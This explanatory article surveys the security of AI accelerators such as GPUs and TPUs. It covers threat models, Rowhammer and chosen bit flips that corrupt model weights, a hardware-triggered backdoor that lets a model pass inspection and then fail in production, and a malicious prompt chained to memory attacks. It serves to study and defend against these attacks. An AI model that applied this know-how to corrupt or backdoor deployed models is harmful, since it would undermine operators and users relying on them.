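# The security of AI accelerators: what has been tested and what is assumed

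## What AI accelerators are and what it means to assure their security

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the parallel arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and an accelerator performs thousands of the underlying multiplications at once. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which NVIDIA and other companies first sold for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Each accelerator depends on a host, an ordinary computer that feeds it data and collects the results. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Ironwood system, which joins 9,216 TPUs to 2,304 host processors.

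Assurance means grounds for confidence that a product meets its stated security requirements. For an AI accelerator, the product includes the chip, its memory, its firmware (the stored software that starts and controls the hardware), the driver software on the host, and the wiring between them. A weakness in any one of these can expose a model or its users' data, even if the rest work as designed.

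### The path of one inference request

Before anyone sends a question to a language model, the operator copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, into the accelerator's own memory, where the chip can read them quickly. *How to Think About TPUs*, from the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a model of 200 billion parameters spread over 32 TPUs. Each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes of weights and reads them from its memory in about 10 milliseconds. Sending the same weights over the link from the host, which carries 16 gigabytes a second on that generation of TPU, would take roughly 0.8 seconds. The weights therefore stay in the accelerator's memory, and every user's request runs against the same stored copy.

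On an NVIDIA system, the application on the host turns the question into numbers and calls CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes what each part of the system is allowed to do from this point. The application and the code it launches on the GPU have the lowest privilege. The kernel driver, which runs in the privileged core of the host's operating system, allocates GPU memory, submits commands and sets up page tables. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Each program has its own page table, which a memory-management unit on the GPU applies to every memory access to keep programs out of each other's data. The page tables are stored in GPU memory.

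The GPU also contains a small control processor, whose firmware initialises the device and manages its resources. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* page describes two message queues between driver software and this processor, one for commands and one for status. The user's data crosses PCIe, the standard connection between a host and its add-on devices, into GPU memory. The arithmetic units then read the data and weights, multiply and add them layer by layer, and write the results to memory. The results return to the host over PCIe.

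A TPU handles the request in much the same way. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that the host streams data into an infeed queue, and the TPU moves it into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory inside the chip's package. The matrix unit takes weights and data from HBM through a smaller on-chip memory. The TPU then puts the results in an outfeed queue, where the host retrieves them.

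### How the kinds differ, and what outsiders can see

A GPU is a general-purpose processor with thousands of arithmetic units, which fetch their operands from registers or shared memory for each calculation. A TPU is less flexible. Its matrix unit is a grid of 128 by 128 or 256 by 256 multipliers, depending on the generation. Each multiplier passes its result directly to the next, so the grid doesn't need to access memory during a matrix multiplication.

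*Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review led from MIT (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), says this regularity has a security benefit. Specialised accelerators mostly avoid instructions whose duration depends on the data, so an attacker who measures timing learns little beyond how long a layer took. This benefit does not extend to a whole TPU. Jouppi and colleagues describe auxiliary processors called SparseCores, which handle irregular lookups and whose instruction times vary with the data.

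Edge accelerators are low-power chips that run models inside devices such as cameras and vehicles. An attacker may own the device or buy an identical one to practise on. In a data centre, few people have physical access to the hardware, but strangers may be using the same hardware remotely.

Outsiders can inspect some layers more fully than others. NVIDIA publishes the source code of one version of its kernel driver, the only version that supports Blackwell and later GPUs. Lin and colleagues patched this driver to find out where the GPU keeps its page tables. According to NVIDIA, the open driver works with the same firmware and CUDA software as the closed one. Most of that firmware and software remains closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State had to infer what the GPU's security processors do by intercepting messages and comparing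 them with NVIDIA's patents. Even then, an NVIDIA talk conflicted with the patents on which processor produces the attestation, the signed report of the device's identity and firmware.

Google gives cloud customers full control of the virtual machine attached to a TPU, along with compiler and runtime logs, and its engineers publish block diagrams, but none of this lets a customer check the circuits. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that in the newest generation Google also designs the host processors, pairing the TPU 8i, its inference chip, with its own Axion processors instead of the x86 processors it used before.

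### What there is to protect, and from whom

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to data can read it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes Attack, in which someone with physical access to a GPU breaches confidentiality by extracting an entire neural network from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

Integrity means that nobody can alter data or computation without authorization. Lee and colleagues report an experiment on an accelerator that researchers built on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA). Disturbing about 0.1% of its clock cycles significantly reduced the accuracy of the model running on it, and the attackers needed no prior knowledge of the model.

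Availability means that the system answers valid requests when they arrive. A malicious circuit that drains an edge accelerator's battery attacks only availability. A product can protect some of these properties but not others. NVIDIA's confidential computing, which aims to keep a workload secret from the owner and other users of a machine, covers confidentiality and integrity but not availability, since whoever controls the host can stop the service.

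Whether a system is secure also depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what a system protects, who the attacker is and what access they have. Lee and colleagues distinguish three positions by how much of the hardware the defender can still trust.

An attacker with access to off-chip components can target the memory and wiring around a chip even when the chip itself is secure. Memory keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off, and for longer when cold. Researchers have used this to recover a model from the host memory of a commercial edge accelerator. An attacker who taps the connection to memory can learn a good deal without reading the data, because the pattern of addresses shows where one layer ends and the next begins. Putting memory inside the chip's package removes the exposed connection, so some threat models treat HBM as trusted. That trust depends on the package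 being hard to open. Gu and colleagues note that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU works on them, and that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it.

An attacker with access to on-chip structures can measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation, which are side channels (unintended signals that reveal something about the data). The attacker can also disturb the clock or supply voltage, or cut the chip open. So far, researchers have recovered models' architecture (the number and shape of the layers) much more easily than their weights. One attempt to extract weights from a commercial edge accelerator did not fully succeed even on very simple networks.

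The remaining position is at a design supplier or a factory, where an attacker can add a hardware trojan to the chip. This malicious circuit typically stays inactive until a rare trigger occurs, so ordinary functional tests miss it. The finished chip then does not match its design.

These categories cover what an attacker can reach, but not how. In cloud services, the attacker is usually a remote user who shares the machine. Programs from different users can take turns on one GPU or run on it at the same time. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who can run ordinary CUDA code and has no other access. Such an attacker can still use Rowhammer to change bits in off-chip memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. On-chip signals can also be reached remotely. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that read power use through a monitoring interface meant for software. They also caution that an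 attacker with full control of the host can potentially read data on its way to the accelerator, without attacking the accelerator itself.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Chips also go wrong without an attacker. In *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues use "reliability" for protection against unintended faults and "security" for protection against intentional threats. The same changed bit can be a reliability problem or a security problem, depending on whether someone changed it deliberately.

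Hardware makers have put considerable work into reliability. Gnad and colleagues placed NVIDIA GPUs in neutron beams, which imitate the natural radiation that upsets electronics, and compared the output of image-recognition networks with the known correct output. Error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory repair small errors, cut the rate of silent errors by 60% to 90%. Some harmful errors still got through because ECC covers memory and leaves many computing units unprotected. On average, 33.9% of the remaining silent errors changed the network's answer on an older Kepler GPU, compared with 5.4% on a newer Ampere one. The two GPUs ran different networks, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the chips.

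Google's Ironwood adds two checks for defects and ageing. Its matrix unit contains a self-test engine, which runs at the factory and again in the data centre. A replay unit picks vector operations at random and repeats them on different circuitry during idle moments. Jouppi and colleagues say this replay has found defective chips that every other screening method missed.

This is not evidence of security. Random sampling will probably catch a defective circuit eventually, because the circuit errs repeatedly. But if an attacker changes a few stored weights, the circuit still calculates correctly, so repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer and doesn't reveal the change. A low rate of random errors is also poor evidence of security. Neural networks usually tolerate small random disturbances to their weights, but Lee and colleagues describe an attack in which 10 to 20 well-chosen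 bit flips reduced a model to guessing. The attacker needed full knowledge of the model, which is a real obstacle, but a low error rate doesn't make that knowledge harder to get.

### From assumed to certified

People call an accelerator "secure" on very different grounds. Five conditions are worth keeping apart.

| Condition | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Assumed | Someone has taken the property as a starting point and offered no evidence for it |
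| Claimed by the vendor | The maker has stated that the product has the property |
| Tested against known attacks | Someone has tried particular attacks on a particular configuration |
| Independently reviewed | People outside the vendor have examined the design and its implementation for weaknesses |
| Certified against a stated requirement | An evaluator has checked the product against a written list and confirmed that it conforms |

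Take the claim "one customer cannot read another's data".

The claim, or something close to it, is easy to find as an assumption. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) proposes protection for data in off-chip memory, and its threat model treats the accelerator hardware as "presumed secure" and on-chip resources as out of an adversary's reach. This is a legitimate way to limit a research problem, but it provides no evidence that any chip on sale isolates customers from one another.

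Vendors' security claims need a close reading because they may concern something other than separating customers from one another. Google (2025) lists an integrated root of trust among Ironwood's features. A root of trust is the small part of a device on which its other security checks depend, and having one does not by itself separate two customers. NVIDIA's confidential computing is more relevant, since it is partly meant to protect a workload from other users.

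Tests have refuted the claim for one configuration. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with ECC switched off, Lin and colleagues ran an attacking program that took turns on the GPU with a victim's program and read the victim's secret cryptographic keys. The setting is realistic, as they found two cloud providers that rent out GPUs of this class with ECC off by default. The result may not apply to other hardware. Lin and colleagues did not study NVIDIA's methods for dividing one GPU into several, which are mostly available on server GPUs with HBM, and nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on those GPUs at the time. If the attack had failed, it would have shown only that this card resists this attack.

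A review can go further than a test, because reviewers also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Gu and colleagues examined confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100, including how the GPU starts up and the separate routes data takes between the GPU and a protected virtual machine, and they reported their security findings to NVIDIA. Their work bears on the claim only in part, because they gave one virtual machine a whole GPU and considered an attacker who controls the host, rather than two customers sharing one chip. They also had no access to the closed firmware.

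A security certificate covers only what its requirements include. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), a set of US government requirements for servers, laptops and similar machines, lists GPUs among a platform's components. It covers the risk that one tenant (software that the platform hosts) could learn about another through physical side effects, but excludes direct attacks by one tenant on another. A server could therefore earn a certificate under this profile without any evaluator testing whether one customer's program can read another's memory. NIAP also assumes that the hardware was not compromised in the supply chain and, because "their integrity cannot be verified", that the roots of trust contain nothing malicious.

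## The argument that hardware security is assumed

NIAP's assumption that roots of trust contain nothing malicious is an example of what several hardware researchers see as a general habit. They argue that people who make models robust depend on chips whose security hardly anyone has checked. The argument has four steps, which come from different papers:

1. Results about a model's robustness suppose that the hardware executes the model faithfully.
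2. Faults and attackers can make the hardware execute it unfaithfully.
3. The accelerators in use have had little independent security testing.
4. Confidence in the whole system, model and chip together, therefore exceeds the evidence for it.

Mathematics and experiments can settle the first two steps. The claim about testing is harder to check because companies don't publish all of their tests, and the conclusion also depends on what people believe about their systems.

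### What a robustness certificate takes for granted

Algorithmic robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs are disturbed, assuming the computer runs the model correctly. Some robustness results are measurements, and others are proofs, which researchers call certificates. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) describe a certified classifier as one that returns a prediction and a radius, where no disturbance of the input smaller than the radius can change the prediction.

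Write f_θ for the function that a model with weights θ computes. A certificate of radius ε for an input x then has this form:

*For every disturbance δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the label of f_θ(x + δ) equals the label of f_θ(x).*

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the disturbance, for instance the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each pixel. The guarantee covers every small change to the input, but only for fixed weights θ. If the chip's memory holds altered weights θ′, the machine computes f_θ′, and the certificate does not apply to that function. It also does not apply if the weights are intact but the arithmetic goes wrong, because the machine then computes some other function.

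A toy classifier with two weights, 3 and 4, illustrates the gap. It multiplies each weight by the matching input, adds the products and answers "yes" if the total is positive. For the input (1, 1), the total is 7. The weight vector has length 5, so a certificate can guarantee that the answer stays "yes" for any disturbance to the input shorter than 7/5, or 1.4. If the bit that stores the sign of the second weight flips, the 4 becomes −4, the total becomes −1, and the classifier answers "no" to the undisturbed input. The certificate is still true of the original classifier. Recalculating it from the damaged weights would give a second valid certificate, with a radius of 0.2, for the wrong answer.

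Measured robustness has the same limitation. If a tester runs thousands of perturbed images through a model, the score describes only the function that the tester's machine computed during the test.

Even working hardware does not compute exactly the function in the proof. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and rounding makes the total of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Jin and colleagues built a search method that uses these rounding errors, which ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³, to find inputs that break certificates. They also proposed a fix that calculates with bounded intervals instead of single rounded numbers.

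Different chips round differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used two NVIDIA GPUs to sum the squares of the entries in a 100 by 100 matrix, where every entry was 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. The researchers therefore write a model's function as f_θ(x; h), where θ is the weights and h is the hardware, because the same weights give slightly different functions on different chips.

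They then showed that an attacker can exploit these differences by altering a model before the victim deploys it. The alteration places a chosen image almost exactly on the border between two labels, so that the GPU's rounding decides which label the image gets. The model can then pass inspection on a development machine and fail in production. Across three image-recognition models, the attack succeeded in more than 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of GPUs, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack failed on one model for an A100 paired with a partitioned A100, because the two gave bit-identical results. It also became much less reliable as the number of chosen images grew. Möller and colleagues tested only NVIDIA GPUs. They also report that some defences worked.

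Altered weights are a more serious problem for certificates than rounding, because they can move the border between labels. An image with a large certified radius usually lies far from that border, so a rounding difference in the seventh decimal place will rarely change its label.

The usual certificates assume that the weights are unaltered, but the mathematics does not require this assumption. Researchers can extend a certificate to cover altered weights by requiring the same label for every θ′ that differs from the original weights θ in at most a stated number of bits. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this problem for networks that store their weights at low precision. An extended certificate still needs a limit on how many bits an attacker can change, which has to come from tests of the hardware.

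The bit-flip attack in the previous section and the Rowhammer attack by Lin and colleagues are good evidence that hardware can violate this assumption. The bit-flip attacker had to know the whole model, but *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns attackers who do not know the model's weights. Lee and colleagues say that many of these weaknesses come from the physics of the circuits, such as interference between neighbouring memory cells, so designers cannot simply remove them as a programmer removes a bug. This work shows what can happen on particular hardware, but not how often it happens in service.

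### Who says that accelerators have gone unchecked

*Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) describes GPUs and TPUs as having "simple but massively parallel security oblivious architectures". It gives no test or reference for that description, so the description is weak evidence about any particular chip. The paper's survey of the literature is stronger evidence. Software security for deep learning had received "significant research attention", while hardware research was "still under development". Side-channel attacks on GPUs had revealed the architecture of networks but not their weights or inputs, and Xu and colleagues said that nobody had explored such attacks on TPUs and edge devices. Most hardware attacks had targeted small networks trained on simple sets of images, such as handwritten digits.

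In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Joseph Clements and Yingjie Lao wrote that, to their knowledge, no study of attacks on machine learning had looked at the security of the supply chain.

In 2025, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues at the University of Florida reported in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that researchers working on methods for verifying chip security had concentrated on popular accelerators, especially GPUs, and had paid little attention to TPUs. The group said researchers had yet to explore the security of some chips built for large language models, naming Groq's language processing units and SambaNova's SN40L.

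Islam and colleagues also found no comprehensive, standardised platform for assessing the security of accelerators. Such a platform would give teams the same benchmarks, measures and procedures, so they could repeat one another's experiments and compare chips fairly. Existing tools mainly assess performance and general correctness. They argue that without a shared procedure, each defence is a "point fix" for a published attack and offers little assurance against the next one. Their group had studied how an attacker sharing an accelerator could corrupt a model's answers, but they call this work preliminary because it examined the models and left out the peculiarities of specific chips.

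Their paper is a short conference survey and does not count the studies it draws on, so it is better evidence that the platform is missing than that little work exists on each kind of chip. Some of the gaps have begun to close. Lee and colleagues had already described attacks on commercial edge accelerators, and *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of ways to use AI to check chip designs, uses accelerators as its motivating example. According to the title of a 2025 conference paper it cites, edge GPUs leak a network's weights.

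The most telling recent evidence comes from *PAGE404* (2026), which examines NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a data-centre GPU, and its Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG), which divides one GPU into several isolated instances. The paper shows that the instances still share some internal structures, which affects their isolation. Its reviewers wrote that it "seems to be the first security analysis of Nvidia's Grace Hopper GPU" and of MIG on it. If they are right, customers were relying on that isolation before any outside researcher had published an analysis of it. The reviewers also had reservations: the attacks did not recover a language model's inputs or outputs, and it was unclear whether they would work on other system architectures.

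*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side channels, repeats the general charge more strongly: "hardware innovation is advancing faster than security evaluation can keep pace". It adds that most existing work deals with algorithmic threats or cryptographic protection and overlooks leaks from hardware. Surveys often open by calling their subject neglected, so eight years of such statements are weaker evidence of neglect than one example of a named product that nobody had examined.

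A different criticism is that researchers study each layer of a system alone. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey from the University of Texas at Austin, Intel Labs and the company Symmetry Systems, say that this makes attacks look harder than they are. They sort attackers by the access they have:

- remote access to the software, for example through a paid service;
- privileged software access, such as control of the operating system;
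- digital access to the hardware, such as reading its performance counters or running a program beside the victim's;
- physical access to the device.

A flaw in one layer can give an attacker one of the stronger positions needed to attack another, so an attack that looks impractical in isolation may not be. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes repeated memory accesses that change stored weights through Rowhammer, and the model then misclassifies its input. Specialists in prompts or memory would each study only one end of this chain. The example shows why the layers matter together, but not that attackers can readily complete the chain.

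### Where catalogues of attacks put hardware

Security teams often work from published catalogues, which makes it important whether those catalogues include the chip. The answer differs between two current ones.

NIST, the US standards institute, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that AI systems also face attacks on the platforms they run on, but leave these to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". For predictive models, they list six attacker capabilities: control over training data, test data, the model or the source code, limits on control over training labels, and the ability to query the model. The list does not include access to hardware. Control over the model comes closest, since Rowhammer also changes weights, but NIST defines this capability as planting a hidden trigger in the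 model or sending malicious updates while several parties train it together. A team that planned its defences from this list alone could protect its training data but overlook attacks on its memory.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes hardware in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry *AI Supply Chain Compromise* lists hardware, data, software and models as parts of the supply chain that an attacker might compromise. A narrower entry, *Hardware*, mentions GPUs, TPUs and embedded devices. Both entries are about the supply chain, so they fit a chip that someone tampered with before delivery better than an intact chip whose memory an attacker disturbs during use. MITRE also runs D3FEND, which links attacks to defences through the "artifacts" they involve, such as files or devices. MITRE has not yet defined any artifacts for either ATLAS entry and asks readers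 to contribute them.

NIST acknowledges that its taxonomy doesn't cover platform attacks and refers readers elsewhere for them. Traditional frameworks can accommodate hardware attacks. Banerjee and colleagues placed a number of them, including inserted trojans and ways around ECC, in ATT&CK, MITRE's older framework for cyberattacks in general. As far as they knew, though, nobody before them had methodically categorised attacks on the software and hardware beneath AI models. Until someone did, readers had no obvious place to find the platform attacks that matter for neural networks.

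### Why people take the chip on trust

Researchers offer several explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The division of labour between fields is the best-supported explanation for the neglect. NIST explicitly leaves platforms to another discipline, and Banerjee and colleagues found that most work covers either algorithms or platforms, but not both. Islam and colleagues add that results on accelerator security are scattered across journals and conferences on cybersecurity, AI and hardware design, and across applications from speech to cars, which makes the subject "daunting" for newcomers. The claim that this separation causes the neglect is a modest inference, because a problem that each field assigns to another is likely to go unstudied.

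There is also direct evidence that closed designs make security harder to review. Outsiders who examined NVIDIA's confidential computing had to infer how the security processors behave, as the previous section described, though they did obtain results. Islam and colleagues call for an open environment in which companies and researchers share design information, testing tools and vulnerability reports. But secrecy also hinders attackers. Lee and colleagues note that an attack based on measuring a chip's power use is harder if the attacker doesn't know how the chip schedules its work.

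There is partial support for the claim that accelerators change too quickly for security testing to keep up. Xu and colleagues describe the constant renewal of GPUs and TPUs as a "moving target" for hardware attacks. The rounding experiments show that two GPUs from the same maker can behave differently in ways that matter for security, so test results from last year's chip may not apply to this year's. The time between a chip's launch and its first independent analysis would be better evidence, but none of these works reports it.

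The idea that buyers choose on performance, and so give makers little reason to invest in security, is conjecture. There is some evidence about designers' priorities. In *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems*, Dave, Marchisio and colleagues (2022) list the budgets an accelerator design must meet as latency, area, power, throughput, accuracy, storage and energy. The list omits security, but their own proposal includes it because they think reliability and security should not be "mere after-thoughts". On buyers, Islam and colleagues quote a Deloitte survey in which 23% of executives named security risks as their main concern about AI. That figure covers AI in general, but it does not fit well with the idea that buyers care only about speed.

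The idea that the cost of laboratory work limits testing is also conjecture, though it is reasonable for physical attacks, which can require lasers, probes and equipment for opening a chip's package. Islam and colleagues say that penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system, depends heavily on human expertise. Nobody in this literature compares the cost of such tests with the budgets available for them. Cost explains less about remote attacks, since Lin and colleagues used only ordinary GPU programs and the attack by Möller and colleagues alters only the model.

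### Three objections

One reply is that researchers have attacked accelerators for years. Lee and colleagues cite more than 170 works in their review. Robustness researchers have studied hardware too. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) describes ways of training a network to withstand errors in its stored bits, including errors that an attacker chooses. Other researchers have presented defences against bit flips at leading security conferences. The field is still small next to the study of algorithmic attacks. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 works on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

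This reply refutes the claim that nobody has studied hardware security. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that few people have tested the chips in use, because many of the attacks were on substitutes. Lee and colleagues describe a successful demonstration of weight extraction on an accelerator much simpler than commercial ones, and say that it is hard for many attacks on inputs and weights to reach high accuracy without "very limiting assumptions". Attacks on laboratory prototypes can show that a class of weakness exists, but even a hundred of them can leave a buyer unsure whether a particular product has it.

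Another reply is that accelerators are hard to attack. Lee and colleagues, one of whom also works at NVIDIA, give several reasons besides the steady timing already described. Many arithmetic units run at once, so an attacker who measures power sees a blend of their signals. The secret is also far larger, since a network can have billions of weights while a cryptographic key may have 128 or 256 bits. Cryptographic chips usually run a published standard algorithm, but neural networks vary so much that an attacker may first have to find out what kind the chip is running.

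These are real obstacles to stealing a whole model, and they help explain why attackers have had more success with architectures than with weights. But they are too limited to support the objection. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that partial information can be damaging. In a medical application, for instance, learning only the category a model assigned to an input may reveal a patient's condition. Regular structure can also help an attacker. In accelerators that compute inside the memory itself, the orderly layout of the cells makes electromagnetic signals easier to pick up. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* even reverses part of the reasoning by attributing noisy measurements to the "dynamic and irregular" execution of deep learning. Whether a workload looks regular evidently depends on the chip and the software, so a buyer can't assume this protection without measuring it. None of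 these obstacles protects a model's integrity against someone who changes a few well-chosen weights. A larger model may lengthen the search for the right bits, but it also gives the attacker more bits to choose from.

The most practical objection is that attackers have easier routes, such as taking control of the host, which Lee and colleagues warn about. In Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* (2024), Ofir Israel, a vice president at the security company Check Point, says that hackers need only target the infrastructure around a GPU to reach the data it processes. An organisation with a limited budget should probably patch any unpatched servers first.

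That advice sets priorities but doesn't establish whether the chip is secure. The easier software route also isn't always available. When confidential computing shuts out the host, security depends much more on the accelerator. A cloud customer who wants to read a neighbour's data doesn't control the host, and the shared GPU may be the most direct way in. Lin and colleagues changed bits in GPU memory to gain privileges their program didn't start with, which shows that a hardware weakness can open the software route and that an attacker can combine the two.

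### Missing research and missing product tests

Some papers complain that researchers have published little about the security of a kind of chip, and others that companies have sold chips without testing their security. Readers can check the first complaint against journals and conference proceedings, and the evidence for it is fairly strong for TPUs and newer chips but weaker for GPUs. Outsiders mostly cannot check the second, because companies test in private.

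Islam and colleagues describe penetration testing of finished chips as industrial practice, so at least some makers look for weaknesses. But their paper mostly reports what the makers of particular products have built. For NVIDIA's H100, it lists protections against software exploits, physical attacks and the replay of old messages, and attestation to support them. For Ambarella's CV52S, a chip for edge devices, it notes that public information about security verification is limited. A customer can learn from a list of protections what the maker intended, but not which attacks the testers tried, how much access they had or what they found.

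The claim about testing is best supported in a narrower form, which is that little independent testing has been published for many accelerators. The makers may have run their own tests and have good reasons for confidence that their customers lack. The remedy depends on whether those tests exist. If they don't, researchers need access to chips, tools and design information. If they exist but are private, the maker needs to disclose them or let an outside evaluator see them.

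The conclusion that confidence exceeds the evidence applies most clearly to customers and outside researchers, who can see only what companies publish. Even for them it is partly an inference, because none of these works measures how much the people who deploy models trust their accelerators, or whether a good robustness score makes them trust the chip more.

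## Why a robustly trained model can still fail on faulty hardware

A robustness score or certificate describes f_θ(x + δ), a model's answer to a disturbed input, and holds only while the weights θ are intact. Training has the same limit. Adversarial training, a leading way to make models robust, looks in its basic form for weights θ that solve this problem:

*Minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of the largest value that L(f_θ(x + δ), y) takes for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.*

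Here L measures the model's error on an input x with correct label y. Training finds the small disturbance of each example that increases this error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. This procedure does not prepare the model for weights that change after training.

Testers usually keep the input disturbance δ too small for a person to notice, but one changed bit in a weight can multiply its value by tens of thousands. The changed weight also stays in memory and can affect every request until someone reloads the model, whereas a disturbed photograph spoils only one answer.

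### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that spell a whole number e, and ten fraction bits that spell a whole number m. For ordinary values, the number they represent is

*(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).*

The weight 0.5 equals 2^−1, so e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, so it multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would hardly affect the model's output.

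Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. If the input to the damaged weight is 1, the product jumps from 0.5 to 32,768 and dominates the sum. Many networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the huge value passes to the next layer.

A single bit flip cannot change an 8-bit integer weight this much. The computer stores a whole number between −128 and 127 and multiplies it by a scale that all the weights in a layer share. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, the scale is about 1/127 and the computer stores 0.5 as 64. Flipping the most significant bit turns 64 into −64, so the weight becomes roughly −0.5. No single flip can change a weight in this layer by much more than 1.

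A bounded error can still be harmful. The toy classifier in the previous section gave the wrong answer after one weight changed sign, and an attacker can combine several bounded errors. The scale is also a stored number, and if it is in floating point, flipping one of its bits could enlarge every weight in the layer.

### How many weights have a dangerous bit

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how common dangerous bits were in 19 image-recognition models of the time, all with 32-bit floating-point weights. They flipped one bit at a time in software and checked the accuracy after each flip. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if at least one of its bits, when flipped, cut accuracy by more than 10% in relative terms, for instance from 90% to below 81%.

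In most models, about half of the parameters were vulnerable, with a range of 40% to 99%. The researchers tested every bit in eight small models that read handwritten digits. Doing the same for one of the larger models would have taken an estimated 942 days, so they tested only exponent bits in the larger models, and in the largest they sampled 20,000 parameters at a time.

The results fit the arithmetic above. In the five models for which Hong and colleagues counted flips by direction, only changes from 0 to 1 did serious damage, because a change from 1 to 0 can only shrink a weight or reverse its sign. Doubling the width of the layers left the share of vulnerable parameters almost the same, so a larger model had more of them. The 99% figure came from a model that used PReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through, whereas ordinary ReLU had blocked many of the errors that came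 from negative weights.

Lower precision helped a great deal in these tests, and an 8-bit version of one digit reader had no vulnerable parameters. But that result covers only single bit flips, and later attackers used several. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) needed an average of 19 flips to reduce an 8-bit image classifier, ResNet-20, to guessing. A 4-bit version gave no further protection, failing after an average of 15.

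### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

Flipping a random bit in a model usually does almost no harm. Hong and colleagues roughly estimated the odds of serious damage for VGG16, a large image classifier. An attacker who knows nothing about the model but can flip the top exponent bit of a parameter has about a 42% chance of causing it. If the attacker instead flips one of the parameter's 32 bits at random, the researchers' conservative estimate is 1.3%.

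Knowing the model improves an attacker's odds much further. The gradient, which training software already calculates, gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each weight changes. Attackers use it to rank bits by how much harm flipping them would do. When Velčický and colleagues ran thousands of attacks on 8-bit networks, 80% of the altered weights had a flip in their most significant bit, which a random flip would hit one time in eight.

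Deliberately chosen bit flips can do far more damage than random ones. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues studied an 8-bit classifier with about 5.5 million weights that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Random errors in 0.1% of its bits, or roughly 44,000 flips, raised its error rate from 4.3% to 5.5%. In a model of the same design, 160 chosen flips raised the error rate to 91%, about the same as guessing.

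Random faults can still ruin a model by chance. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 simulated trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with 8-bit weights. Each trial flipped bits at random at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 trials its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. The researchers traced some of these failures to single bits that could each cause the collapse alone.

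An attacker who cannot choose which bits to flip can also keep trying. Hong and colleagues simulated this with a database of the bits that Rowhammer had flipped in 12 sets of computer memory. They did 25 runs for each set, with up to 300 attempts per run, confined to the memory of the program running VGG16. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs seriously damaged the model, though the number was 24 for one set and one for another. The program crashed in just 6 of the 300 total runs, so an operator would often have had no obvious sign of trouble.

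### Bit flips against adversarially trained models

The attacks described so far lower a model's ordinary accuracy, which a routine check would reveal. In *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping*, Ghavami, Movi and colleagues (2021) tried to remove only a model's robustness. They trained four 8-bit image classifiers with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, then searched for bits to flip that would reduce robustness as much as possible while barely changing the answers to clean images.

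| Model and image set | Flips | Accuracy before and after flips | Robustness without TRADES | Robustness with TRADES | Robustness after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3, handwritten digits | 30 | 99.1%, 98.4% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
| FCN-2, handwritten digits | 49 | 89.4%, 89.0% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5, small photographs | 71 | 79.8%, 78.9% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
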